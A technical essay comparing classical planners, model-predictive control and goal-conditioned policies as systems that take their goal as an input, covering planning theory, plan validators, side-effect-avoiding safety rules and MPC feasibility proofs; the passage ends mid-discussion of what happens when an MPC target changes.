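# Classical planners and model-predictive control as precedents for AI systems that take their goal as an input

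## How a system can take its goal as an input

A goal-parameterized system receives its goal as an input while it is running, so people can change the goal without rebuilding or retraining the system. An operator enters a destination, a temperature or a list of photographs to take, and the program works out how to achieve it. Oil refineries have used such programs since the 1970s. In May 1999 another, the Remote Agent, took control of the NASA probe Deep Space 1. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the operators told the Remote Agent which goals to achieve in a given period and left the individual commands to the software.

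When a system's goal is separate from the mechanism that pursues it, the goal looks easy to change, so such systems interest people who worry about correctability. Correctability is how readily people can change a system's goal, repair its model or stop it, and have the change take effect. How much the separation improves correctability depends on the mechanism.

Suppose an operator sends a delivery robot in an office building to room A and then, perhaps while the robot is still in the corridor, to room B. Engineers could build this robot in at least three ways, and the instruction "room B" has a different function in each.

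### A classical planner

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a described starting state to a described goal. Most are modeled on STRIPS, designed at the Stanford Research Institute for a robot that moved between places and pushed boxes. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note, described the design before the code was finished. The published version is *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971).

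The planner takes three inputs. The first is a list of statements about the starting state, such as "the robot is in the corridor". The second is a description of each available action, giving its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (which statements it adds to the list and which it deletes). For example, the action *goto(x, y)* requires the robot to be at x, deletes "the robot is at x" and adds "the robot is at y". These action descriptions are written by hand and make up the domain model. The third input is the goal, which is also a statement, such as "the robot is in room A".

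STRIPS begins by trying to prove the goal from the starting list. If the proof fails, the program picks an action whose effects would supply what is missing, here *goto(corridor, A)*. If that action has a precondition that does not yet hold, such as an open door, then opening the door becomes a subgoal. The program repeats the test on each new list of statements until the goal follows from one of these lists or it runs out of options. To send the robot to room B, the operator replaces one statement in the goal and leaves the domain model and the search unchanged.

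PDDL, a common language for describing planning problems, has this division built in. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) introduced it in *PDDL* for a planning competition, so that rival planners could work on the same tasks. A "domain" defines the predicates, the possible actions and their effects, which the manual calls the physics. A "problem" specifies an initial situation and a goal, and any number of problems can use the same domain.

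An example in the manual shows how a planner uses a goal. Someone at home has a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck in it, and wants to take the dictionary and briefcase to the office but leave the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves everything inside it, so a correct plan takes the paycheck out first. If the goal didn't include keeping the paycheck at home, a plan that carried it to the office would be just as correct.

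The domain model has a similar gap. Nilsson and Fikes adopted the rule that whatever an action description does not mention stays unchanged, because proving this again at every step would have slowed the search badly. If nobody wrote down that a fire door locks behind the robot, the planner can produce a route that leaves the robot stranded.

### Model-predictive control

Model-predictive control (MPC) works with quantities such as position and speed, where STRIPS works with statements. The controller repeatedly optimizes a short plan against a model, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. It receives a model that predicts the next state from the current one and the motor commands, a cost to minimize, a set of constraints, and a horizon, which is the number of steps it plans ahead. In a slightly simplified form of the problem that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues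 (2026) give in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, with a target written into the cost, the controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (x_k - r)^\top Q\,(x_k - r) + u_k^\top R\, u_k$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \quad x_k \in \mathcal{X}, \quad u_k \in \mathcal{U}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps, $u_k$ the command at that step, $f$ the model and $N$ the horizon. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how the controller trades off distance from the target against effort. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the positions and speeds the robot may have, and $\mathcal{U}$ the commands its motors can take. The goal is the target $r$, which engineers call a setpoint or reference. If a user replaces the coordinates of room A with those of room B, the next optimization steers the robot towards B. The target can also move. *Application Set Approximation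 in Optimal Input Design for Model Predictive Control* (2013), for example, writes the cost with a separate reference value for each future step.

A model-predictive controller carries out only the first step of each plan and then plans again, which lets it cope with surprises. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid. A fixed list of moves gets the robot to its goal in still air but fails once wind pushes it off course. A rule that responds to the robot's actual position still gets it to the goal in the wind.

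A requirement can be a constraint or a penalty in the cost. Every accepted plan must meet a constraint, while a penalty only raises the cost of plans that break the requirement, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If "stay a metre away from people" belongs to $\mathcal{X}$, the controller accepts no plan that breaks it. If it is one more term in the sum, a heavy enough weight on reaching room B can make the robot pass within a metre of someone.

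A limited planning horizon can also leave the robot stuck. Suppose room B is on the far side of a long wall and the way round takes more steps than the controller plans. Any detour then scores worse than staying at the wall, so the robot may drive up to it and stay there while obeying every constraint. Designers commonly deal with this by having a route planner supply nearer targets one after another. Industrial plants use a similar hierarchy. In the typical plant that Qin and Badgwell (2003) describe in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, one optimizer computes settings for the whole plant every day, another refines them for each unit every hour, and the MPC controller moves the unit towards them minute by minute. Here another program does the operator's job of changing the controller's target.

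The idea of planning, acting briefly and planning again appeared in print in the 1960s, but industry made it practical. According to Qin and Badgwell, Shell Oil first applied it in 1973, and Jacques Richalet and colleagues published the first account of industrial applications in 1976. Chemical processes suited the method because they change slowly, which gave 1970s computers enough time to compute each plan.

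### A goal-conditioned policy

The remaining design is a goal-conditioned policy, a trained network that maps the current situation and a goal directly to an action, without searching while the robot runs. Given a camera image and the goal "room A", for example, it outputs a motor command.

These networks come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its central tool is the value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. Earlier systems, such as Horde (2011), learned a separate value function for each goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a single network for all goals, a change traced in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It replaced the usual $V(s; \theta)$, the value of state $s$ given network weights $\theta$,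 with $V(s, g; \theta)$, where $g$ is the goal. In the simplest version, the network receives the state and goal joined into one long input. A related network scores each possible action for a given state and goal, and the system takes the action with the highest score. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) writes this policy as a function from states and goals to actions, $\pi : \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{G} \to \mathcal{A}$.

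This design does not compare a predicted outcome with the goal. "Room B" is a set of numbers in the input, and weights fixed during training determine how those numbers affect the robot. If the network was never trained to respond to those numbers, the robot's behaviour depends on how well the network generalizes from other goals.

Sometimes a policy generalizes well to new goals. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a small grid maze with four rooms, using goals in only three of them, and it could then reach goals in the fourth. This is almost exactly the delivery robot's problem, but the conditions were favorable. The training data contained the correct values for the goals it covered and included positions in the fourth room, and the network represented places and goals with the same features. The experiment shows that a policy can follow a goal it never trained on, but it doesn't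 guarantee that the policy will follow other new goals.

An MPC controller and a neural network that takes its goal as an input can be given the same target, so an operator at a control panel might see no difference between them. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that in setpoint tracking, the standard job of an industrial MPC controller, goals are often in the same space as states, which suits these networks.

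### Five properties of a "swappable goal"

The phrase "swappable goal" suggests five properties: a new goal changes behaviour without retraining, plans obey stated constraints, the system reports when no plan exists, people can check a plan before it runs, and people can stop the system. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. The Remote Agent's engineers, for instance, listed rejecting unachievable goals and changing goals from the ground as separate objectives to demonstrate.

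All three designs are meant to allow a change in behaviour without retraining. A planner or an MPC controller can do this for any goal its model can express, within the limits of its search. Whether a trained policy can do it has to be tested for each goal. An MPC controller takes up a new target at its next step, whereas a robot halfway through carrying out a plan for room A needs something to interrupt the plan and call the planner again.

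Industrial MPC could follow a new setpoint before it could enforce constraints. According to Qin and Badgwell, the algorithm that Shell engineers presented in 1979 followed a setpoint without constraints, and the handling of limits remained somewhat improvised until a 1983 version included them in the optimization. PDDL had safety constraints from the start, but they were weak. A plan could violate a constraint along the way as long as the condition held again at the end, and it didn't have to fix a violation that was already present at the start. Under such a rule, a robot may prop open a fire door while it works if it closes the door afterward, and it may leave open a door it found open. The 1998 competition did not use these constraints, and according to *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the planning field's main conference, the subset of the language for the 2000 competition left them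 out. A basic goal-conditioned policy has no input for constraints, so any caution must come from training or from outside the policy. Mangharam (2026), in *Foundations of Agentic Intelligence*, complains that in reinforcement learning, performance comes first and safety is an afterthought.

If room B is locked and the key is lost, a planner can report failure. But STRIPS limits the effort its theorem prover spends on each proof, so it may report failure because it gave up too early. In MPC, when the target is part of the cost function, an unreachable room B only raises the cost of every plan, and the controller drives as close as it can without reporting a problem. The optimization has no solution only when the constraints cannot all be satisfied at once. Qin and Badgwell report that early industrial versions had no clear way to handle that case, and that later ones dropped low-priority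 constraints to satisfy more important ones. This keeps the plant running but does not report that the task is impossible. A policy network returns an action for every input, even when the goal is a room that does not exist. A low value estimate might serve as a warning, but that estimate is also learned and may be wrong.

Nilsson and Fikes kept operators, the descriptions that the planner manipulates, separate from the routines that move the robot, so a complete plan exists, and can be checked, before the robot moves. The PDDL manual describes a separate checking program, which takes a problem and a proposed sequence of actions and tests whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether the goal holds at the end. This check doesn't rely on the planner being correct, but it does rely on the domain model being accurate. An MPC controller also produces a predicted path, but it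 replaces that path at every step, so approving one prediction does not approve the whole path the system will take. A policy gives only its next action, unless someone runs it forward in a simulator.

Stopping a system depends least on its design. On Deep Space 1, a separate task in the probe's ordinary flight software carried all messages between the Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. When ground controllers ended the experiment, this task cut off the messages and then shut down the Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues say that this control did much to convince the project that controllers could easily take back the spacecraft. It is an external safeguard, meaning a check, limit or stop that is outside the planner and works whatever goal the planner is pursuing. A switch that cuts power to the delivery robot's motors would be the same kind of safeguard if a policy network controlled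 the robot.

### What theorems, records and experiments can show

If its assumptions hold, a theorem can cover every goal and starting state, which testing cannot do. For planners, the central question is whether the search will find a plan if the domain model allows one. For MPC, it is often whether a controller that finds an allowed plan now will find one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car whose controller plans too short a distance ahead, brakes too late for an obstacle and reaches a state from which no allowed plan remains. A proof can rule this out for the modeled car, but it does not cover a real car whose brakes are more worn than the model assumes.

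Operating records cover real equipment and can include faults that nobody thought to model. An unexpected anomaly cut short one of the Remote Agent's runs in flight, after long testing on the ground. But operating records usually lack a comparison and tend to favour success. Qin and Badgwell relied mainly on data from MPC vendors, and invited only companies with documented successful applications. Such a survey can show that the technology works in many plants, but not how often it failed or how much of the safety came from the controller rather than the alarms and people around it.

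In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one component and keep the rest fixed, as Schaul and colleagues did when they withheld the goals in one room. These experiments are usually limited to a small, simulated world and goals that the experimenters chose. Experiments become more important as learning replaces the hand-built parts. Gammelli and colleagues describe current robots as lying on a spectrum from structured, model-based pipelines to systems learned end to end. Between these extremes, a designer can keep the search and replace the hand-written model with a world model, which learns to predict the results of actions. The robot still searches for a way to room B, but any guarantee about the route now depends on how accurate the network's predictions are.

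## What is proved about classical planners and the safety rules added to them

Proofs about classical planners concern a planning task, a mathematical object with four parts. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, write it as

$$\Pi = \langle V, A, I, G \rangle.$$

$V$ is a finite set of facts, such as "the robot is in the corridor". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and every fact outside the set counts as false. $I$ is the initial state, and $G$ contains the facts that the goal requires. Each action $a$ in $A$ has a set of preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, a set $\mathrm{add}(a)$ of facts that it makes true and a set $\mathrm{del}(a)$ of facts that it makes false. The action is possible in state $s$ if $s$ contains all of $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, and it leads to the state

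$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible at the point where it occurs and the final state contains all of $G$. The definition puts no condition on facts outside $G$, as the example of the paycheck in the briefcase showed.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

A planner is sound if every sequence it returns is a plan in this sense, and complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists. A simple exhaustive search has both properties. A task with $n$ facts has at most $2^n$ states, so a program that starts from $I$ and keeps exploring unvisited states must eventually reach a goal state or run out of states. The argument does not depend on $G$, so it covers every goal expressible with the facts in $V$.

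Exhaustive search is impractical for large tasks, because thirty facts already allow more than a billion states. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a task has any plan is PSPACE-complete, so better methods are unlikely to remove the problem in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and complexity theorists generally assume that no fast method solves all cases of one.

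Bylander shows that planning needs only this much memory by describing a search that splits the plan in the middle. To decide whether state $S_2$ is reachable from state $S_1$ within $N$ steps, the program tries every possible midpoint $S_3$ and checks whether it can get from $S_1$ to $S_3$ in half the steps and from $S_3$ to $S_2$ in the other half. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain. At any moment the program stores roughly one midpoint for each level of splitting, and there are about $\log_2 N$ levels, so even a plan with $2^n$ steps requires about $n$ stored states. Bylander also shows that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE, by turning each move of a computer with limited memory into a planning action. A planner that solved every task quickly could then solve every PSPACE problem quickly.

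The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. If actions can make facts true but never false, it becomes NP-complete, and no fast method is known for that case either. Bylander found fast methods only for narrow classes of task. One includes a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a textbook exercise in stacking blocks, where a planner can always unstack everything and then build the required towers from the table up.

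These results describe the worst case, and planners solve many practical tasks quickly. But engineers who need an answer within a fixed time usually have to give up completeness, so a plan may exist even when the planner reports failure, as was true of STRIPS.

### Checking the planner's answer

A proof that an algorithm is sound does not rule out bugs in the program that implements it, and fast planners are complicated programs. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A validator starts from $I$, tests each action's preconditions in turn, applies its effects and tests whether the goal holds at the end. People can therefore use plans from a source they don't trust, including a language model, as long as they trust the validator.

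Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in VAL, a widely used validator for PDDL. VAL confused certain facts, such as (P O AOB) and (P OA OB), which are identical without their spaces. This let them construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also rejected some valid plans and crashed on 111 benchmark problems from planning competitions, though the benchmarks did not expose the false acceptances.

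Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a replacement in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They first defined what a valid plan is, for the part of PDDL that most competition problems use. Then they proved that their validator agrees with the definition:

$$\text{check}(P, \pi) \text{ succeeds} \iff P \text{ is well formed and } \pi \text{ is a valid plan for } P.$$

Isabelle generated a working program from this, and it ran about as fast as VAL. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files or the interface that displays the result. People still have to judge whether the formal definition matches PDDL's intended meaning. That is easier than inspecting VAL, because the definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines in Isabelle and 224 in VAL.

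When a planner reports that no plan exists, a validator has no sequence of actions to run. The first planning competition for unsolvable tasks discouraged guessing with a penalty: a planner that wrongly reported a task unsolvable could lose its place in that whole domain. Eriksson and colleagues worked out a way to check such reports. Suppose room B is locked and its only key has gone. Let $S$ be the set of all states in which the door is locked, no key is available and the robot is outside room B. This set has three properties:

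- It contains the initial state.
- It contains no goal state.
- Every action that is possible in a state in $S$ leads to another state in $S$, because unlocking the door requires a key and no action produces one.

The robot can therefore never reach room B. Eriksson and colleagues call such a set an inductive certificate and prove that one exists exactly when the task has no plan. If there is no plan, the set of all reachable states is such a certificate.

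Since $S$ can contain an enormous number of states, a planner has to describe it with a logical formula. For several standard types of formula, a checker can test the three properties in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the task. But the formula may be huge, and Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* offers a more flexible format, in which a certificate derives unsolvability from simple statements by fixed rules. The software project *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* provides a checker proved correct in the proof assistant Lean 4.

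Wang and Abdulaziz handle tasks whose actions take time and can overlap. Their system translates the task into timed automata (simple machines with clocks) and passes these to a fast but unverified program. A verified checker then checks the certificate that program produces. They also proved the translation correct, because otherwise the certificate could be about the wrong problem.

In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz compared a leading planner with their own verified one and found that the leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed. An operator who believed such a report might give up a useful task, or drop a safety rule because it seemed to make the task impossible.

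### Weld and Etzioni's safety rules

A validator accepts any plan that reaches the goal, however destructive. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. It also describes a program that must bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

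Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a numerical measure of harm, but finding the best plan may require comparing all plans, so they instead added two kinds of rule that an ordinary planner could handle. They kept the standard assumptions of classical planning: the planner has complete and correct information about the initial state, only its own actions change the world, and each action is indivisible and has deterministic effects. Each action description must also list every fact that the action changes.

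The stricter rule, *dont-disturb*, protects a condition $C$ throughout the plan. Let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after action $j$ of a plan with $n$ actions. A substitution $\theta$ replaces the variables in $C$ with particular objects, such as one named file. The plan satisfies *dont-disturb*($C$) if, for every step $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta,$$

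where $\models$ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. If $C$ held for a particular file at the start, it must still hold for that file after every step.

The rule does not require the planner to repair existing violations. If $C$ is the condition that Gore's files are private and one of them is already public, that file may stay public. Rules of this kind also cannot contradict each other, because a plan that does nothing satisfies all of them. Ordinary constraints on behaviour require a condition to be true, and no program can decide in every case whether a set of such constraints is consistent.

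The weaker rule, *restore*, requires the planner to clean up. With respect to a goal $G$, a plan satisfies *restore*($C$) if, for every $\theta$,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; \big(W_n \models C\theta \;\text{ or }\; G \models \neg C\theta\big).$$

*restore*($C$) constrains only the final state, and it doesn't apply if the goal itself requires $C$ to be false. Under *restore*(compressed($f$)), a program may decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterward.

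Weld and Etzioni rank *dont-disturb* above the goal and the goal above *restore*. If deleting protected files is the only way to free disk space, the program should refuse the order. If carrying out an order unavoidably leaves a file uncompressed, the program should still carry out the order. The definition of *restore* makes an exception for goals that formally contradict the rule, but the goal in this second case may not contradict it, so the planning procedure abandons any cleanup that it cannot achieve.

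The ranking makes the program harder to correct in one respect, because a user cannot override a *dont-disturb* rule by giving the program a new goal. If the rule is wrong, somebody has to edit it. The ranking also protects the files from a careless order.

Here is how the rules work in the disk example. The user adds the rule

$$\textit{dont-disturb}\big(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file})\big),$$

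which means that anything that starts out on the disk or on the backup tape must always remain on at least one of them. The goal is to bring disk use below 90%, and the planner considers deleting *paper.tex*, which has no backup. Before adding any action, the planner compares each effect of the action with each rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. Deletion makes "*paper.tex* is a file" false. The rule then fails unless the other half is true, so the test returns the condition "*paper.tex* is not on tape". That condition holds at present, so the planner tries to repair the plan. It has four options:

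- *Disavow* the effect, if it was already true at the start and the action therefore makes nothing worse. This doesn't work here, because *paper.tex* exists at the start.
- *Confront* the effect, if the action has it only under some condition. The planner then adds a subgoal to make that condition false. If a command deleted files only when a certain setting was on, for example, the planner could turn the setting off first. Plain deletion has no such condition, so this doesn't work either.
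- *Evade* the violation by making the condition returned by the test false. The planner can do this by writing *paper.tex* to tape before deleting it.
- *Refuse* to add the action, go back and look for another way to free space.

Evasion produces a plan to write the paper to tape and then delete it from the disk. The rule holds at every step because the paper is always on the disk or on tape. If the machine had no tape drive, the planner would have to refuse and look for something else to delete.

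The test takes little computation, an amount proportional to the number of effects times the size of the rule. Its influence on the whole search is harder to predict, since refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore but may force the planner to search much deeper, or even forever, for a safe plan. The test can also be too cautious when an action contains variables that the planner has not yet filled in. Weld and Etzioni accept the possible loss of completeness in that case to keep the plans sound and safe. Under their assumptions, the planner never returns a plan that breaks a *dont-disturb* rule, but it may miss a safe plan that exists.

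Weld and Etzioni's method gives no equally firm guarantee for *restore*. It first finds a plan for the goal without considering tidiness, and then adds cleanup actions. The planner may therefore choose an action whose mess cannot be cleaned up, even when another action would achieve the goal without leaving a permanent mess. They report that this did not happen in the cases they investigated, and suggest that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

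Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction, but Weld and Etzioni only sketched an extension to cover it. A program that prevented people from causing harm would need to know what those people were trying to do and when they had finished. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find such a program extremely annoying.

### A valid plan that does harm

The *dont-disturb* guarantee relies on complete action descriptions. To see what happens when one effect is missing, suppose that the backup tape in the disk example has room for only one file, so writing a new file erases the old one. The tape currently holds the only copy of *thesis.tex*. An accurate description of the backup action would read:

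- Preconditions: file $f$ is on the disk, and file $g$ is on tape.
- Adds: file $f$ is on tape.
- Deletes: file $g$ is on tape.

If the modeller forgets the last line, the planner finds the same plan as before, which is to write *paper.tex* to tape and then delete it from the disk.

| Fact | At the start | At the end, in the model | At the end, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk use is below 90% | No | Yes | Yes |
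| *paper.tex* is on the disk | Yes | No | No |
| *paper.tex* is on tape | No | Yes | Yes |
| *thesis.tex* is on tape | Yes | Yes | No |

Each action is possible when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end. In the model, each document stays on the disk or on tape throughout, so the plan also passes the *dont-disturb* test. A formally verified validator would accept the plan without contradicting its correctness theorem, because the plan is valid for the task as written. But the backup action, which the planner added for safety, has destroyed the thesis. With the missing line in place, the test would have flagged that action, and the planner would have had to copy the thesis back to the disk first or find another way to free space.

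Similar harm follows if the other assumptions fail, for example if the tape drive fails to write the file or a colleague erases the tape a minute later. A certificate of unsolvability also depends on the domain model. If the model omits the fact that the caretaker's office issues spare keys, a checker will confirm that the robot cannot enter room B even though it can.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex real setting is inevitably incomplete, whether people write it or a machine learns it. Engineers have discovered errors in spacecraft planners' models during flight, and a language model could make the same kind of omission when writing the action descriptions.

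### Planning with fewer side effects

Even with a perfect domain model, Weld and Etzioni's rules protect only the conditions that someone thought to list. Some later work makes the listed conditions easier to enforce. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), the modeller still writes a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, and the planner learns during its search which states inevitably lead to that condition becoming true. In a large-scale experiment, this often worked better than only discarding states in which the condition was already true.

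Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, reduce the need for such a list. They start by defining a side effect as any fact that the plan changes although the change is not part of the goal. To find a plan with as few side effects as possible, they convert the task into one where actions have costs. In the new task, the planner first reaches the original goal and takes a special action that ends the real plan. It must then account for every fact that the goal does not mention, using a bookkeeping action that costs 0 if the fact is unchanged or one that costs 1 if it has changed. They prove that this conversion is correct, so the lowest-cost plan for the new task contains a plan for the original task with the fewest side effects.

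The paper's main example shows that counting changes is a poor measure of harm. A robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon cannot enter oily cells, and the truck can clean only three cells. The ordinary plan changed 17 facts and the plan with the fewest changes altered 13, but both cut the animals off from all three destinations they might want to reach.

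Klassen and colleagues therefore define a second kind of side effect, which occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterward. If $H$ is a list of agents and goals, each with a weight $w$, the planner minimizes

$$\sum_{(g,i) \in H} w(g,i)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer achieve } g\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In the truck example this plan blocked only one of the three destinations. They tested the method on eleven more problems adapted from standard benchmarks. Ordinary plans blocked one or two of the listed goals in four of these, and the new plans blocked none. Three of the four were really the same problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects, so this is a small demonstration. A third version of the method protects the particular routes or procedures that other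 agents intend to use, so that they don't have to plan again.

Planning that avoided side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. On the truck problem, planning time rose from half a second to 38 seconds when the planner protected the animals' goals. Irrelevant objects also slowed the conversion. In a warehouse problem, preparing the task took one second with one copy of each object and about 50 seconds with three copies.

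The list $H$ can include the robot's own future goals. Someone who expects to redirect the delivery robot from room A to room B could put room B on the list, and the planner would then prefer routes to room A that keep room B reachable. The weights can represent how likely each future goal is. This directly supports a later change of goal, whereas the basic definition of a plan allows plans in which the robot locks itself in room A.

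The protection penalizes side effects but does not forbid them. If every route to the factory blocks the beaver, the truck still goes, by the least harmful route. Under a *dont-disturb* rule, the planner would return no plan. It is also harder to check that a plan has the fewest possible side effects than to check the plan itself, because a validator cannot rule out one with fewer side effects that the search missed. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) proposes certificates that let an independent checker confirm that no better plan exists.

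The method requires a modeller to describe what the other agents can do and list the goals worth protecting. A robot that preserves the listed goals may disrupt unlisted ones even more. The method assumes that the other agents act only after the robot has finished, and it protects only the next goal they might pursue, not a series of goals. It also needs facts that can represent the harm. If the domain model has no fact for "the vase is broken", the method does not penalize breaking the vase.

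Hand-written planning domains often lack such facts, because people write them for a specific job. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest that learned domain models could make the problem worse, because people may be less aware of everything a plan can change and so specify less complete goals. They also suggest that a detailed learned model might help by letting a planner recognize side effects that its users had not considered.

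Another approach is to ask the user what the program may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the environment into free features, which the program may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features. The program treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. Locking is a constraint, so the program rejects any course of action that might change a locked or unknown feature, even briefly. Unlike classical planning, their framework allows actions with uncertain outcomes, as long as the program has the correct probabilities.

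In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest path crosses a clean carpet, and other routes require moving boxes or opening a door. Asking about every object would exhaust the user's patience, so the robot's program first finds the best route assuming it may change any feature it is unsure about, and notes which ones that route changes. It then treats some of these as off-limits, finds the best route again, and repeats this until no new features appear. Only the carpet, two boxes and one door turn out to matter. A third box and another door never affect the best route, so the program doesn't need to ask about them.

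If the program may ask about only $k$ features, it chooses the question that minimizes the maximum regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done if the program had asked about a different set of $k$ features, and the maximum is taken over the preferences the user might have. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best question by this standard. In 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, its questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search, which took much longer as $k$ grew.

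A badly chosen question can make the robot slower but not less safe, because the robot still changes only what the user has permitted. The 2018 method is designed to improve a safe route the program already has. A sequel by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the program has no safe route yet. The program asks as few questions as it can to find a safe course of action or prove that none exists.

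Treating unknown features as locked gives some protection against gaps in the model. A household robot that leaves the doors as it found them will not let the cat out, even if its model omits the cat. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the program has a complete model of what each action changes. If the robot's vacuum cleaner frightens the cat and the model has no feature for this, the program cannot ask about it.

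## What is proved about model-predictive control when its target changes

An MPC controller replaces its plan at every step, so the main theorem about MPC covers the whole series of plans. It establishes recursive feasibility, meaning that if the controller finds an allowed plan now, it will find one at every later step.

### Shifting the old plan

The simplest version adds one condition to the optimization problem in the first section, which is that every plan must end exactly at the target. At time $t$, with measured state $x(t)$, the controller solves

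$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k), \qquad \ell(x,u) = (x-r)^\top Q\,(x-r) + (u-u_r)^\top R\,(u-u_r)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_0 = x(t), \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \quad x_k \in \mathcal{X}, \quad u_k \in \mathcal{U}, \quad x_N = r.$$

Here $u_r$ is the command that holds the system still at the target. The system must be able to stay at the target, which requires $r \in \mathcal{X}$, $u_r \in \mathcal{U}$ and $f(r,u_r) = r$.

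Suppose the controller has an allowed plan at time $t$, with commands $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and predicted states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N = r$. It carries out $u_0$, and the system moves to $x_1$ as predicted. Now drop the first command from the old plan and add "stay at the target" to the end:

$$u_1,\; u_2,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1},\; u_r \qquad \text{with states} \qquad x_1,\; x_2,\; \dots,\; x_N = r,\; r.$$

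The new plan obeys the constraints because every step before the last comes from the old plan, which obeyed them, and the last step stays at the target, which obeys them by assumption. The new plan also ends at $r$, so at least one allowed plan exists at time $t+1$. The same argument applies to every later step.

The optimizer will usually find a better plan than the shifted one, but it doesn't have to. The proof only requires that the shifted plan be allowed, so a controller whose optimizer runs out of time can fall back on it. A network trained to imitate the controller's commands computes no plan, so it has no such fallback.

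Shifting also shows that the controller makes progress. The shifted plan no longer includes the cost of the first step, and its extra step at the target costs nothing. If $V(t)$ is the lowest cost the optimizer can achieve at time $t$, then

$$V(t+1) \;\le\; V(t) - \ell(x_0,u_0).$$

The total cost falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken. Since the total cost can't go below zero, the costs of the individual steps must shrink towards zero. If $Q$ penalizes every deviation from the target $r$, the state therefore approaches $r$.

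The standard journal reference for such proofs is *Constrained model predictive control*, by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000). The textbook *Model Predictive Control*, by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), gives a more general version, in which the plan may end anywhere in a terminal set around the target, as long as some known control rule can keep the system inside that set without breaking a constraint. The added step then follows that rule, and an extra cost on the final state preserves the argument about progress. These proofs usually rely on some condition on how plans end, because minimizing a cost over a short horizon does not by itself make a system stable. The car that brakes too late for an obstacle has no such condition, so its plans can end at a speed from which it can no longer stop in time.

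### When the target changes

The shifted plan ends at the old target. If an operator changes $r$ between steps, that plan no longer meets the end condition, and the proof fails.

A small example shows that the controller can fail too. A number $x$ must stay between 0 and 10 and can move by at most 1 per step, and every plan has three steps and must end at the target. From $x = 2$, a target of 4 is feasible because the controller can plan to move to 3, then to 4, and then stay. If the operator changes the target to 9, no allowed plan exists, since three steps get no further than 5. The optimizer then returns no plan and so no command, even though 9 is within the limits and could be reached in seven steps.

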